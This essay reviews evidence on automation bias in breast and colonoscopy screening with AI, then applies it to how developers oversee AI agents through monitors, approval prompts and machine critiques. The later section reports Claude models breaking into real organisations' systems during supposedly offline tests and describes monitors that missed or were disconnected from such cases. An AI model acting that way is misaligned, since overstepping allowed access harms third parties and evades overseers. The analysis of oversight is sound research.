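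Kim and colleagues did not test cases in which the software missed an aneurysm, but many of the radiologists said afterwards that they trusted the software to be highly sensitive and worried little about what it might miss. Two said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark for legal reasons, even if they doubted that the patient had an aneurysm. More training in reading scans would not change that decision, because the radiologist already doubts the mark.

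### What enriched test sets do to the figures

A researcher would need thousands of ordinary screening cases to find a few cancers that the software had missed. All these experiments therefore used enriched sets, with far more disease or machine errors than a clinic would see, and this enrichment affects the results in more than one way.

The high share of wrong suggestions makes the overall loss look larger than it would be with fewer machine errors. In Dratsch's last 40 cases, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and the inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% of the mammograms correctly. If only 5% had been wrong and the radiologists had responded in the same way, they would have rated about 77% correctly, even though each wrong suggestion would have done as much harm.

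Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women at a realistic prevalence, so that 50 have cancer, and the software fails to mark ten of these cancers. If readers' detection of those ten fell from 46% to 21%, as in Alberdi's study, they would miss two or three more. To make up for this, the software would have to raise their detection of the 40 marked cancers by about six percentage points. Researchers can use an enriched set to help estimate the loss on unmarked cancers, but the balance between losses and gains depends on how often the software fails.

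Readers in a screening clinic may not respond to each error as the readers in Alberdi's experiment did. A third of the unmarked cases in the experiment contained cancer, while almost none do in a clinic. Because of the low-prevalence effect, clinic readers might miss an even larger share of the unmarked cancers.

Enrichment could have the opposite effect on responses to false marks. Kim and colleagues consider a typical aneurysm program, with a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5%, in a population where 2% of people have an aneurysm. By Bayes' rule, only about 10% of its positive results would be correct. (The paper gives 11.3%, which is the ratio of true positives to false ones.) In the experiment, half of the scans had only correct marks, and the radiologists had seen five more correct examples beforehand. A radiologist who saw nine false results for every true one might soon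 become sceptical and accept fewer false marks, but might also dismiss more true ones. Researchers can therefore tell whether the net effect is good or bad only by counting cancers and recalls in routine screening.

### Detection without AI after routine use

Doctors who get used to an aid might also do worse without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, in which AI software highlights possible adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) on the screen. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) at four Polish centres that introduced such software. It compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those performed without AI in the three months after.

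The study covered 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced doctors. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it arrived, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working without it. The rate fell by six percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

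The study can't show that the doctors lost any skill, although many people describe the result as deskilling. The doctors may have recognised adenomas as well as before but searched less actively because they were used to waiting for the software to highlight them. The researchers also did not assign procedures to the two periods at random, so the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have been less likely to have adenomas, or something else may have changed. Comparable centres that did not introduce AI would have helped to rule out a general decline over the same months. It is also unknown whether the lower rate lasted.

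Adenomas are also not rare. The doctors found adenomas in more than a quarter of their patients before they started using AI, so they had regular practice at spotting them. Any such fall might be larger or smaller in mammography, where an unaided reader can go through hundreds of cases without finding a cancer.

Even if the fall was real, the software could still be worth using. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma by about 9 and 14 percentage points. Suppose this share rises 9 points above its original level when doctors use AI and falls 6 points below it when they don't. Doctors will then find adenomas in more patients overall if they use AI in more than 40% of procedures. The loss would matter most for patients at clinics where doctors often switch between working with AI and without it.

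A decline in unaided detection would also complicate experiments that test the aid. If doctors who normally use AI are tested with and without it, their unaided results may already be worse than they once were. In the Polish centres, this could make the software's measured benefit up to six percentage points larger than it would be among doctors who had never used it.

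## Breast screening programmes: detection before and after machine assistance

Screening programmes record which women radiologists recalled and which later turned out to have cancer. With enough of these records, researchers can see whether a programme finds more cancers when its radiologists have machine assistance. They can't establish this with a test set full of cancers and machine errors. Older computer-aided detection (CAD) looked useful in tests, but records from American clinics showed no gain in detection. Newer AI has done better in a large Swedish trial.

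### A reading test in Italy

Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD) of interval cancers*, tested 19 radiologists from screening programmes in Tuscany. The test set held 120 mammograms that the Florence programme had originally reported as negative. Of the women screened, 31 had developed cancer within the next two years. Each radiologist read the set without CAD and then, a week or two later, with printouts of the CAD marks.

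The radiologists found the cancer in 32.2% of readings without CAD and 42.1% with it. They also recalled 23.9% of the healthy women with CAD, up from 16.9% without it. The calculated signal detection measure d′ was about 0.5 both times, so without the software the radiologists could have found about as many extra cancers by relaxing their criterion for recall.

The scoring also made it impossible for CAD to reduce detection. If a radiologist reported a cancer on the first reading, Ciatto and colleagues counted it as found on the second reading too, even if she no longer reported it. This matched the intended use of CAD, in which radiologists should never drop a suspicion because the program didn't mark it. But the radiologists didn't use it that way. The program failed to mark 16 of the cancers, and the 19 radiologists' readings of these came to 304. They reported a suspicion in 77 of these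 readings without CAD, and in only 31 with it.

Counting what the radiologists actually reported gives a different result:

| Cancers | Readings | Reported without CAD | Reported with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the program | 285 | 113 (40%) | At most 171 (60%) |
| Not marked | 304 | 77 (25%) | 31 (10%) |
| All | 589 | 190 (32%) | At most 202 (34%) |

The figures with CAD are upper limits because some radiologists may have left out a marked cancer that they had reported the first time. Losses on unmarked cancers cancel most of the gains on marked ones, so the gain of ten percentage points shrinks to two at most.

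Some of the lost detections had probably been lucky guesses, because 15 of the 16 unmarked cancers showed only minimal signs on the mammogram. Without CAD, the radiologists recalled 22% of the women with such signs, hardly more than the 17% of healthy women. The absence of CAD marks clearly made them less willing to recall women, but these mammograms showed little visible evidence to overlook.

Ciatto and colleagues also estimated how much the official ten-point gain would be worth in Florence, where screening found about 75% of cancers. Among the cancers it missed, 11.9% had been clearly visible and 26.1% had shown minimal signs. In the test, CAD raised detection of these two kinds by 12.4 and 8.4 points. The expected gain across all cancers was therefore:

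0.25 × (0.119 × 12.4 + 0.261 × 8.4) ≈ 0.9 percentage points

So even with scoring that favoured CAD, a large gain in the test implied a very small one in the programme.

### Older CAD in American clinics

American regulators approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began paying extra for it in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it for about three quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

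The first large study of how computer-aided detection (CAD) affected routine screening appeared in 2007. The researchers linked 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states to cancer registries to identify who had received a cancer diagnosis within a year. Seven of the facilities had introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002, and all seven used ImageChecker, the program that Alberdi and colleagues later studied in Britain.

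| At the seven facilities | Before CAD | After CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 84,900 | 31,186 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Healthy women recalled | 9.8% | 12.8% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

Recalls and biopsies clearly rose, but the changes in sensitivity and in cancers found were small enough to be due to chance. Only 156 women had cancer in the period with CAD, so the study could have missed a real gain. However, d′ works out at about 2.1 both before and after, so the change again looks like a relaxed criterion. The researchers estimated that facilities recalled about 157 more women and performed 15 more biopsies for each extra cancer found with CAD.

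A follow-up study of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres found much smaller harms. At the centres that introduced CAD, the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9% and sensitivity did not change, according to NEJM Clinician.

Early users of computer-aided detection (CAD) may have needed time to learn the system, and many early mammograms were on film. A 2015 study used 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD, to allow for learning, did not change the results.

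A separate analysis covered 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with CAD and some without. They found 89.6% of cancers without CAD and 83.3% with it. Because each radiologist was compared with herself, differences in skill between radiologists can't explain the gap.

This is still weak evidence that CAD caused misses. The 107 radiologists read only about 46,000 mammograms without CAD, which at the study's average rate would include about 230 cancers, so a gap of six percentage points amounts to about 15 women. Radiologists also worked with CAD at some sites and without it at others, and they may have used it more for difficult mammograms. The researchers advised caution about this result.

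Neither study recorded which cancers the software had marked, so neither can separate gains on marked cancers from losses on unmarked ones, though the types of cancer detected give a hint. The software was good at marking calcifications, often the visible sign of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts. In the 2007 study, detection of these early cancers rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms with CAD, while detection of invasive cancers fell from 2.98 to 2.63. Radiologists may have found more of the cancers that the software marked well and fewer of those it marked less well. But neither change was statistically significant in that study, and only the rise in early cancers was significant in the 2015 study.

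Useful marks were hard to pick out from the rest. On the most optimistic estimate cited in the 2015 study, CAD would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and the radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it.

### The MASAI trial

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results of the Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 105,900 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, as is usual in Sweden. In the other group, an AI score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them.

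The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the size of each group, from which the approximate numbers of cancers follow:

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
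| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Number of interval cancers | About 82 | About 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Number of cancers found at screening | About 338 | About 262 |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interim analysis published in 2023 found that AI also reduced radiologists' screen-reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

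### Why the trial did not establish a 12% reduction

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower in the AI group, and many reports presented this as an effect of the AI. According to the ecancer article, AI-supported screening reduces later cancer diagnoses by 12%, and Allegretto gives the same figure in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. The margin was 20%, so the researchers had to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times that of the control group. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.2, so the trial showed non-inferiority. But the interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with no difference, as well as with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

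The AI group had about 11 fewer interval cancers than the control group, but if AI made no difference, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 13 in either direction. A trial would need roughly 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a real 12% reduction.

The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), large (38 against 48) or of types that tend to be more aggressive (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues report these differences without a statistical test.

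The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it does not settle the matter in favour of AI. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers, so finding more cancers at screening raises it even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been about 78%.

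Radiologists in the AI group found about 76 more cancers at screening. If all of these would otherwise have been diagnosed within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers. It had about 11 fewer, and even the most favourable end of the confidence interval is only about 37 fewer. Many of the extra cancers would therefore probably have gone undetected until the next screening or later. Finding them early may help some of these women, but others may get treatment for a cancer that would never have harmed them. Following both groups through later screening rounds would help show how many cancers fall into each category.

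Still, radiologists using the AI did far less reading and recalled no larger a share of healthy women, and interval cancers very probably rose by no more than 18%, if at all. This is a good reason for a programme short of radiologists to consider adopting it.

### What MASAI can show about automation bias

The trial compared two complete screening workflows. It did not measure how readers responded to a low AI score or a missing mark, and the overall result can be good even if far fewer of the cancers with low AI scores are detected.

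The trial's published totals don't show how well readers detected cancers that the AI scored low. Suppose the AI gave high scores to 90% of the cancers. Sensitivity would be about 80.5%, as in the trial, if readers found 81% of the high-scored cancers and 74% of the low-scored ones, which is about the control group's rate for all cancers. It would also be 80.5% if they found 85% of the high-scored cancers and only 40% of the low-scored ones.

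Researchers could narrow this down by running the AI on the control group's mammograms afterwards and comparing how many of the cancers it scored low were found by readers in each group. These cancers should be similar in the two groups because the women were assigned at random.

Even this comparison would not isolate automation bias, since low-scored mammograms in the AI group usually had one reader instead of two. Losing the second reader can itself reduce the number of cancers found. In the Italian test, pairs of radiologists who recalled a woman if either was suspicious found 46.1% of the cancers, while radiologists working alone found 32.2%. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to randomly assign single readers to see or not see the AI's output.

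The trial provides evidence against large overall harm from automation bias. If readers had neglected low-scored mammograms so badly that the losses far outweighed the gains elsewhere, the AI group would have had many more interval cancers than the control group. The confidence interval makes such a large difference unlikely.

### Why newer AI may have done better than older CAD

The most obvious explanation is a better algorithm. In the Italian test, the older program marked 82% of the healthy women's mammograms, so a mark gave radiologists almost no information. MASAI's method would have been pointless with such a program, because nearly every mammogram would have gone to two readers. Newer software can rank mammograms well enough to pick out a large group in which cancer is very rare.

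Fewer false marks should also help, since people respond more readily to alerts that are often true. But this could worsen automation bias on unmarked mammograms. When a program marks few mammograms, readers spend most of their time on unmarked ones that are nearly all healthy, so they have more reason to relax. With a better program, readers could then be more likely to miss each cancer it fails to mark, though there would be fewer of these cancers.

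Radiologists also worked differently. In American clinics, CAD's marks went to a radiologist who would have read every mammogram anyway. In MASAI, the AI score determined which mammograms a second radiologist read. This explains the lower workload, but it can't by itself explain the extra cancers detected, because no mammogram in the AI group had more readers than it would have had in the control group. The radiologists must have found those cancers because of how they used the AI's marks and scores.

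The readers may have needed less evidence to recall women with high scores and more to recall women with low scores, which is what well-informed readers should do. They could then find more cancers without recalling more healthy women. The identical specificity in the two groups fits this, but Gommers and colleagues' totals don't show whether it happened.

The better algorithm is probably the main reason, because the drop in false marks and the new way of working both depend on it. The evidence can't confirm this, since MASAI changed all three at once. A trial could separate the causes by showing some radiologists the AI's marks while two readers still read every mammogram, and showing others the AI's scores without the marks.

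Differences between the studies may also explain part of the contrast. The American studies compared facilities and periods that could have differed in other ways, while MASAI assigned women at random. The sensitivities aren't comparable either, because the American researchers counted cancers diagnosed within one year and the Swedish researchers counted those diagnosed within two years, which gives missed cancers more time to appear. American radiologists also recalled around 9% of healthy women, compared with 1.5% in Sweden.

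### Letting software clear mammograms without a reader

In MASAI, a radiologist read every mammogram. Some researchers propose letting AI clear the lowest-scored mammograms without a human reading, but the difficulty is deciding where to set the score threshold.

*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation using 114,229 past mammograms from one American institution. Of these, 864 (0.76%) came from women who were diagnosed with cancer within a year. An AI model called Mirai gave each mammogram a risk score, and the researchers compared the scores with the radiologists' original decisions.

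At a threshold of 0.20, the software would have cleared 85,220 mammograms, or 75% of the total, including 223 with cancer. Radiologists had found cancer in 141 of those 223 and missed it in the other 82, so the net loss would have been 141.

Radiologists might make up some of this loss on the mammograms they still read, because they would have more time for each one and cancer would be more common among them. At this threshold, the remaining mammograms included 66 cancers that radiologists had originally missed. Bernstein and colleagues assume for illustration that radiologists would find 30% of these, or 20, which reduces the net loss to 121.

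The same data show how much radiologists would have to improve to break even:

| Threshold | Mammograms cleared | Cancers lost that radiologists had found | Missed cancers still in the readers' pile | Share of these they must find to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% | 2 | 147 | 1% |
| 0.03 | 21% | 11 | 142 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 30 | 129 | 23% |
| 0.10 | 56% | 75 | 100 | 75% |
| 0.20 | 75% | 141 | 66 | Impossible |

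At a threshold of 0.20, the programme would still lose 75 cancers even if radiologists found every cancer they had previously missed. At 0.05, a 23% improvement would be enough to keep the number of missed cancers from rising, so the programme would miss no more than before under the 30% assumption, and radiologists would have 36% less to read.

Nobody knows whether an improvement of 23% is realistic. Clearing 36% of the mammograms would raise the prevalence of cancer among those left for the readers only from 0.76% to about 1.1%. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists missed far fewer cancers in the laboratory, where half of the cases had cancer, than in the clinic. An increase of a third of a percentage point should have a much smaller effect, so most of the improvement would have to come from readers having more time, or from their knowing that the AI had already removed the safest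 cases. Bernstein and colleagues recommend measuring the improvement by having radiologists read the same images with and without AI triage.

A threshold of 0.20 has been described as mathematically optimal because it gives the best balance of sensitivity and specificity. But this calculation gives equal weight to the share of cancers cleared without a reading and the share of healthy mammograms kept for reading. With 131 healthy mammograms for every cancer, it treats clearing one cancer as no worse than 131 unnecessary readings. A missed cancer is surely worse than the loss of about two hours of a radiologist's time, which is what those readings would take at a minute each.

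A programme could instead decide which mammograms to clear by how many readings it takes to find each cancer. Radiologists found one cancer for every 1,371 mammograms scored at or below 0.05, and one for every 397 scored between 0.05 and 0.20. A programme willing to do up to 1,000 readings to find one cancer should therefore clear the first group and keep reading the second.

Clearing low-scoring mammograms also spares healthy women from being recalled. Radiologists had recalled 2,444 healthy women whose mammograms scored at or below 0.05, about 81 for each cancer they found in that score range. A programme has to weigh the recalls avoided as well as the reading time saved.

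Removing the human reader from mammograms that the software scores as low risk avoids automation bias, but it doesn't protect patients. If a single reader who has grown careless still finds 40% of the cancers in those mammograms, removing her means those cancers are missed too. This is justified only if she could prevent more harm by spending her time elsewhere.

It would also be harder to notice if the software got worse. A clinic could have radiologists read a random 5% of the cleared mammograms, but at a threshold of 0.05, these roughly 2,000 mammograms would contain only two or three cancers. The clinic would need to combine results over many years or with many other clinics, or wait for interval cancers to appear.

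The simulation comes from a single institution and follows women for only one year. Mirai analysed only ordinary two-dimensional images, while the radiologists sometimes had three-dimensional ones as well, so the figures could be quite different for another model or hospital. Bernstein and colleagues offer the method as a way for clinics to analyse their own records and do not recommend either threshold.

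### Interval cancers with low AI scores

*Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) is a small Norwegian study of 46 interval cancers in women from Bergen. Two radiologists had read each woman's three-dimensional mammogram without finding the cancer. When the researchers later ran AI software on the same mammograms, it scored 19 of the 46 (41%) as low risk.

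Radiologists had already missed all 46 cancers, so clearing the 19 low-scored mammograms would have lost none of them. Clearing low-scored mammograms loses only cancers that radiologists would have found, and a collection of interval cancers contains none of those. The 41% figure is therefore not the share of cancers that clearing would lose.

Three experienced radiologists reviewed the 46 mammograms, knowing where each cancer had appeared but not what the AI had marked. They judged that 12 of the 19 with low scores had shown nothing at the site that warranted a recall, and that only one had shown an obvious cancer. Seven of the 17 with the highest score had shown an obvious cancer, which the original readers should have caught.

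The AI's strongest mark was on the cancer in only 16 of the 27 mammograms with intermediate or high scores. In the other 11, a reader who checked only the strongest mark would have missed the cancer, as many of Kunar's volunteers did when a box was in the wrong place.

Moshina and colleagues estimate that AI could have helped radiologists find 11% to 22% of the interval cancers earlier. The lower figure counts only the five obvious cancers that the AI marked correctly, and the higher one adds five with subtle signs. Both figures hold only if radiologists would have acted on every correct mark. The reviewers knew where the cancers were, which may have made the signs look clearer than they would have in routine work.

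The same kind of review could test for automation bias in MASAI. The Norwegian radiologists had worked without AI, and only one of the 19 low-scored interval cancers was an obvious miss. If low scores make readers less careful, obvious misses should be more common among the low-scored interval cancers in MASAI's AI group than among those in its control group. Reviewers who didn't know which group a mammogram came from could count the obvious misses.

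## Reviewing AI output and AI agents with machine flags

AI developers screen records on a far larger scale than any breast screening programme. Their models write code, run commands and use the internet for hours at a time, producing more records than staff could ever read. Developers therefore run automated monitors over the records, and people examine some of what the monitors flag. Serious misconduct appears in only a tiny share of the records.

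OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during internal use in ways earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, then restored it on a limited basis after adding measures including monitoring of whole sequences of actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to break out of a testing environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

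Anthropic's assessment of four cybersecurity incidents suggests how rare the worst events are. In these incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

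The four incidents involved seven test runs, so only about one in 1.3 million flagged transcripts contained an incident. A person who spent a minute on each flagged transcript would need about 150,000 hours, or more than 70 working years. A minute would seldom be enough, because the runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. No developer appears to have published how many flags a monitor in routine use raised, how many were true, and what human reviewers decided.

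Sometimes a monitor doesn't flag a case because it never examined it. Before the large search, Anthropic had scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts, but it missed the fourth incident because it had overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a larger gap, in which a setting meant for internal use switched off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging of flags, so reviewers received no flags from the contractor chats. Reviewers can't tell from an empty queue whether nothing is wrong or the monitor is disconnected. Developers could guard against this by regularly sending known bad cases through the monitor, as airports do when they insert fictional bombs into X-ray images.

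### Approving an agent's requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue", which is similar to alert fatigue, for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably safe, but thinks a rate this high suggests many users approve by reflex.

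The approval rate alone isn't enough to tell whether a user is reviewing requests carefully. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would reject only that one and approve 99.9%, while a user who approves 97% rejects 30. She has a 3% chance of stopping the dangerous request if she picks those 30 at random, but she will probably stop it if she reads every request and rejects the 30 that look doubtful.

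Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. This shows that they are willing to refuse, but people often reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they think it is dangerous.

By the reasoning in the first section, some careless approval may be justified. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous and a ten-second check catches half of the dangerous ones, a user spends about 56 hours checking for each dangerous request she stops. That is surely worthwhile to protect a company's production database, but not to protect a scratch file.

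A test with planted commands provides better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier behind "auto mode", which checks an agent's actions so that users don't have to approve each one. The classifier blocked 937 (89%).

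| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked and 5% of those it allowed. Adding a tester's review to the classifier would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. The testers did not see the classifier's decisions, so reliance on the classifier can't explain why they missed the remaining 110.

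Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. That decline fits the low-prevalence effect, since nearly every request they had seen was harmless. However, people who approve quickly also get through more requests, so they may be overrepresented among the late tests. More than 80% of testers approved the command even early on, before they had much time to form a habit. Some may not have recognised the danger, and others may not have cared because the test environment held none of their own work. Developers might be more careful with their own code, but knowing they were being evaluated may also have made these testers more careful.

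Anthropic sells the product and used these results to justify making auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. It also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and another model graded the harm. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage will be lower even if the harm per session is the same.

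Auto mode prompts a person for a decision far less often, usually after the classifier has blocked something. The requests she reviews are more likely to matter, but the actions that the classifier allows run without anyone reading them, as when software clears a mammogram without a radiologist. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Machine-written critiques of code

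Developers also use models to help people judge other models' work. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to point out errors in ChatGPT's answers. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python programming experience, spent about 50 minutes reviewing each example. Some started from a blank page and some from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. Raters then compared the reviews without knowing who or what had written them.

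CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did alone. On code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors who started from its comments wrote more comprehensive reviews than those working alone, and raters preferred the assisted reviews about 60% of the time. But CriticGPT's reviews contained far more trivial or imaginary problems than people's did. Contractors removed some of these, so the assisted reviews had fewer such problems than CriticGPT's own but more than the unaided ones.

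Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote critiques that were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so they contributed mainly by filtering out false alarms. The ready-made comments may have discouraged them from searching, or they may have been unable to find the remaining bugs anyway. Comparing how many of the bugs CriticGPT missed were found by contractors working with and without it would show which explanation is right.

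All the code in the main tests contained a known bug, so these were enriched test sets like those used with radiologists. In a test closer to ordinary work, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques and gave only 6% a similarly poor rating.

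Persuasion may explain some of that difference, because the contractors were judging complaints they had just read, without an answer key. Even if we accept their judgments, about three in four of CriticGPT's complaints did not reveal a serious problem. In a test that did have an answer key, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, and they did not do significantly better with critiques. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critics could not find those bugs either. These figures are mainly of historical interest because models have improved greatly at programming since 2024, but a stronger critic makes it harder for a reviewer to add anything beyond removing false alarms.

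### Showing evidence or showing a verdict

A machine can help a reviewer by giving her an answer or by giving her material she can use to reach her own. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared these two kinds of help at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Raters judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. An AI fact-checker also judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgments that matched its final verdict.

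Across 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several unaided raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, versus 71.3% for the raters. Using low confidence as an alert, by sending those 280 sentences to people and accepting the AI's verdicts on the rest, raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

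Jain and colleagues then assigned separate groups of raters, averaging 72 people each, to different kinds of help. These are the results on the 280 hard sentences:

| What raters saw | Correct when the AI's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
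| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Showing raters the AI's verdict and reasoning helped most when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong, so average accuracy did not significantly improve. Showing only the evidence helped less when the AI was right, but did not measurably reduce accuracy when it was wrong. It was the only kind of help that significantly raised average accuracy on these sentences. When several people with the evidence judged each hard sentence, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may be sound and useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them.

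Showing raters two opposing arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", avoided the harm from wrong verdicts but gave no benefit. Raters may have ignored the arguments.

In a later round with the same pool of raters, evidence no longer helped significantly on the hard sentences, and the full display with verdicts and confidence made raters less accurate than no help at all. Unaided individuals had improved from 75.1% correct across all the sentences in the first round to 82.7%. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, though the better raters may also have been more likely to keep taking part. Either way, a company that chose its display by testing new staff could find that it makes reviewers less accurate a few months later.

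A popular remedy for automation bias is to have the system provide explanations for its output. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often don't improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

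A reader can accept a fluent explanation without checking it, just as she can a verdict. Romeo and Conti therefore recommend explanations that prompt people to verify the answer, since studies have found that people who put more effort into verification are less complacent about wrong advice. Their review excluded conference papers and preprints, which include much of the research on AI assistance, so it may have missed relevant experiments. But its conclusion is consistent with Jain's finding that quotations helped more reliably than reasoning.

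### Help with safety judgements

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a later study that Jain worked on, covered a broader range of safety tasks. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether a model was being deceptive or whether an agent's plan was unsafe. At least three people answered each question under each condition, and the researchers used the most common answer.

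Without help, the groups of raters answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, and Claude Sonnet alone answered 65.3% correctly. The raters were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right on 78% of the questions.

Shi and colleagues then tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with short reasons. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The changes per 100 questions work out as follows:

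| Help from | Extra right answers where the model alone was right | Right answers lost where the model alone was wrong | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | 4.8 | 5.6 | −0.8 |
| Gemini | 7.3 | 5.3 | +2.0 |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but the raters did much worse on questions the models got wrong. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, they were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with Sonnet's help. This loss matters most in oversight, because a human check is useful only when the machine is wrong.

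The raters saw Sonnet's answers in random order and without confidence scores, so they could not have been deferring to its ranking. Yet when Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong and another listed answer was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in one set of questions and 16% in another. Choosing at random from three answers would have been right about 33% of the time. The wrong answer, or the reason given for it, must have been more convincing.

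Raters also recognised fewer unsafe plans when they had AI help judging detailed plans for AI agents. They recognised 89.7% without help, 81.2% with help from Sonnet and 84.9% with help from Gemini. Their accuracy on safe plans rose, so they may have adopted a stricter criterion for calling a plan unsafe, with no loss of d′.

Shi and colleagues warn that their comparison of conditions does not establish that the help caused the differences. Their question set was also enriched with questions that models often get wrong. If Sonnet had been right on 95% of the questions and raters had responded in the same way, its help would have added about seven right answers per 100 and lost fewer than one. However, a lost answer might be a failure to catch an unsafe plan, which is the reviewer's job.

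### What a model's silence leaves out

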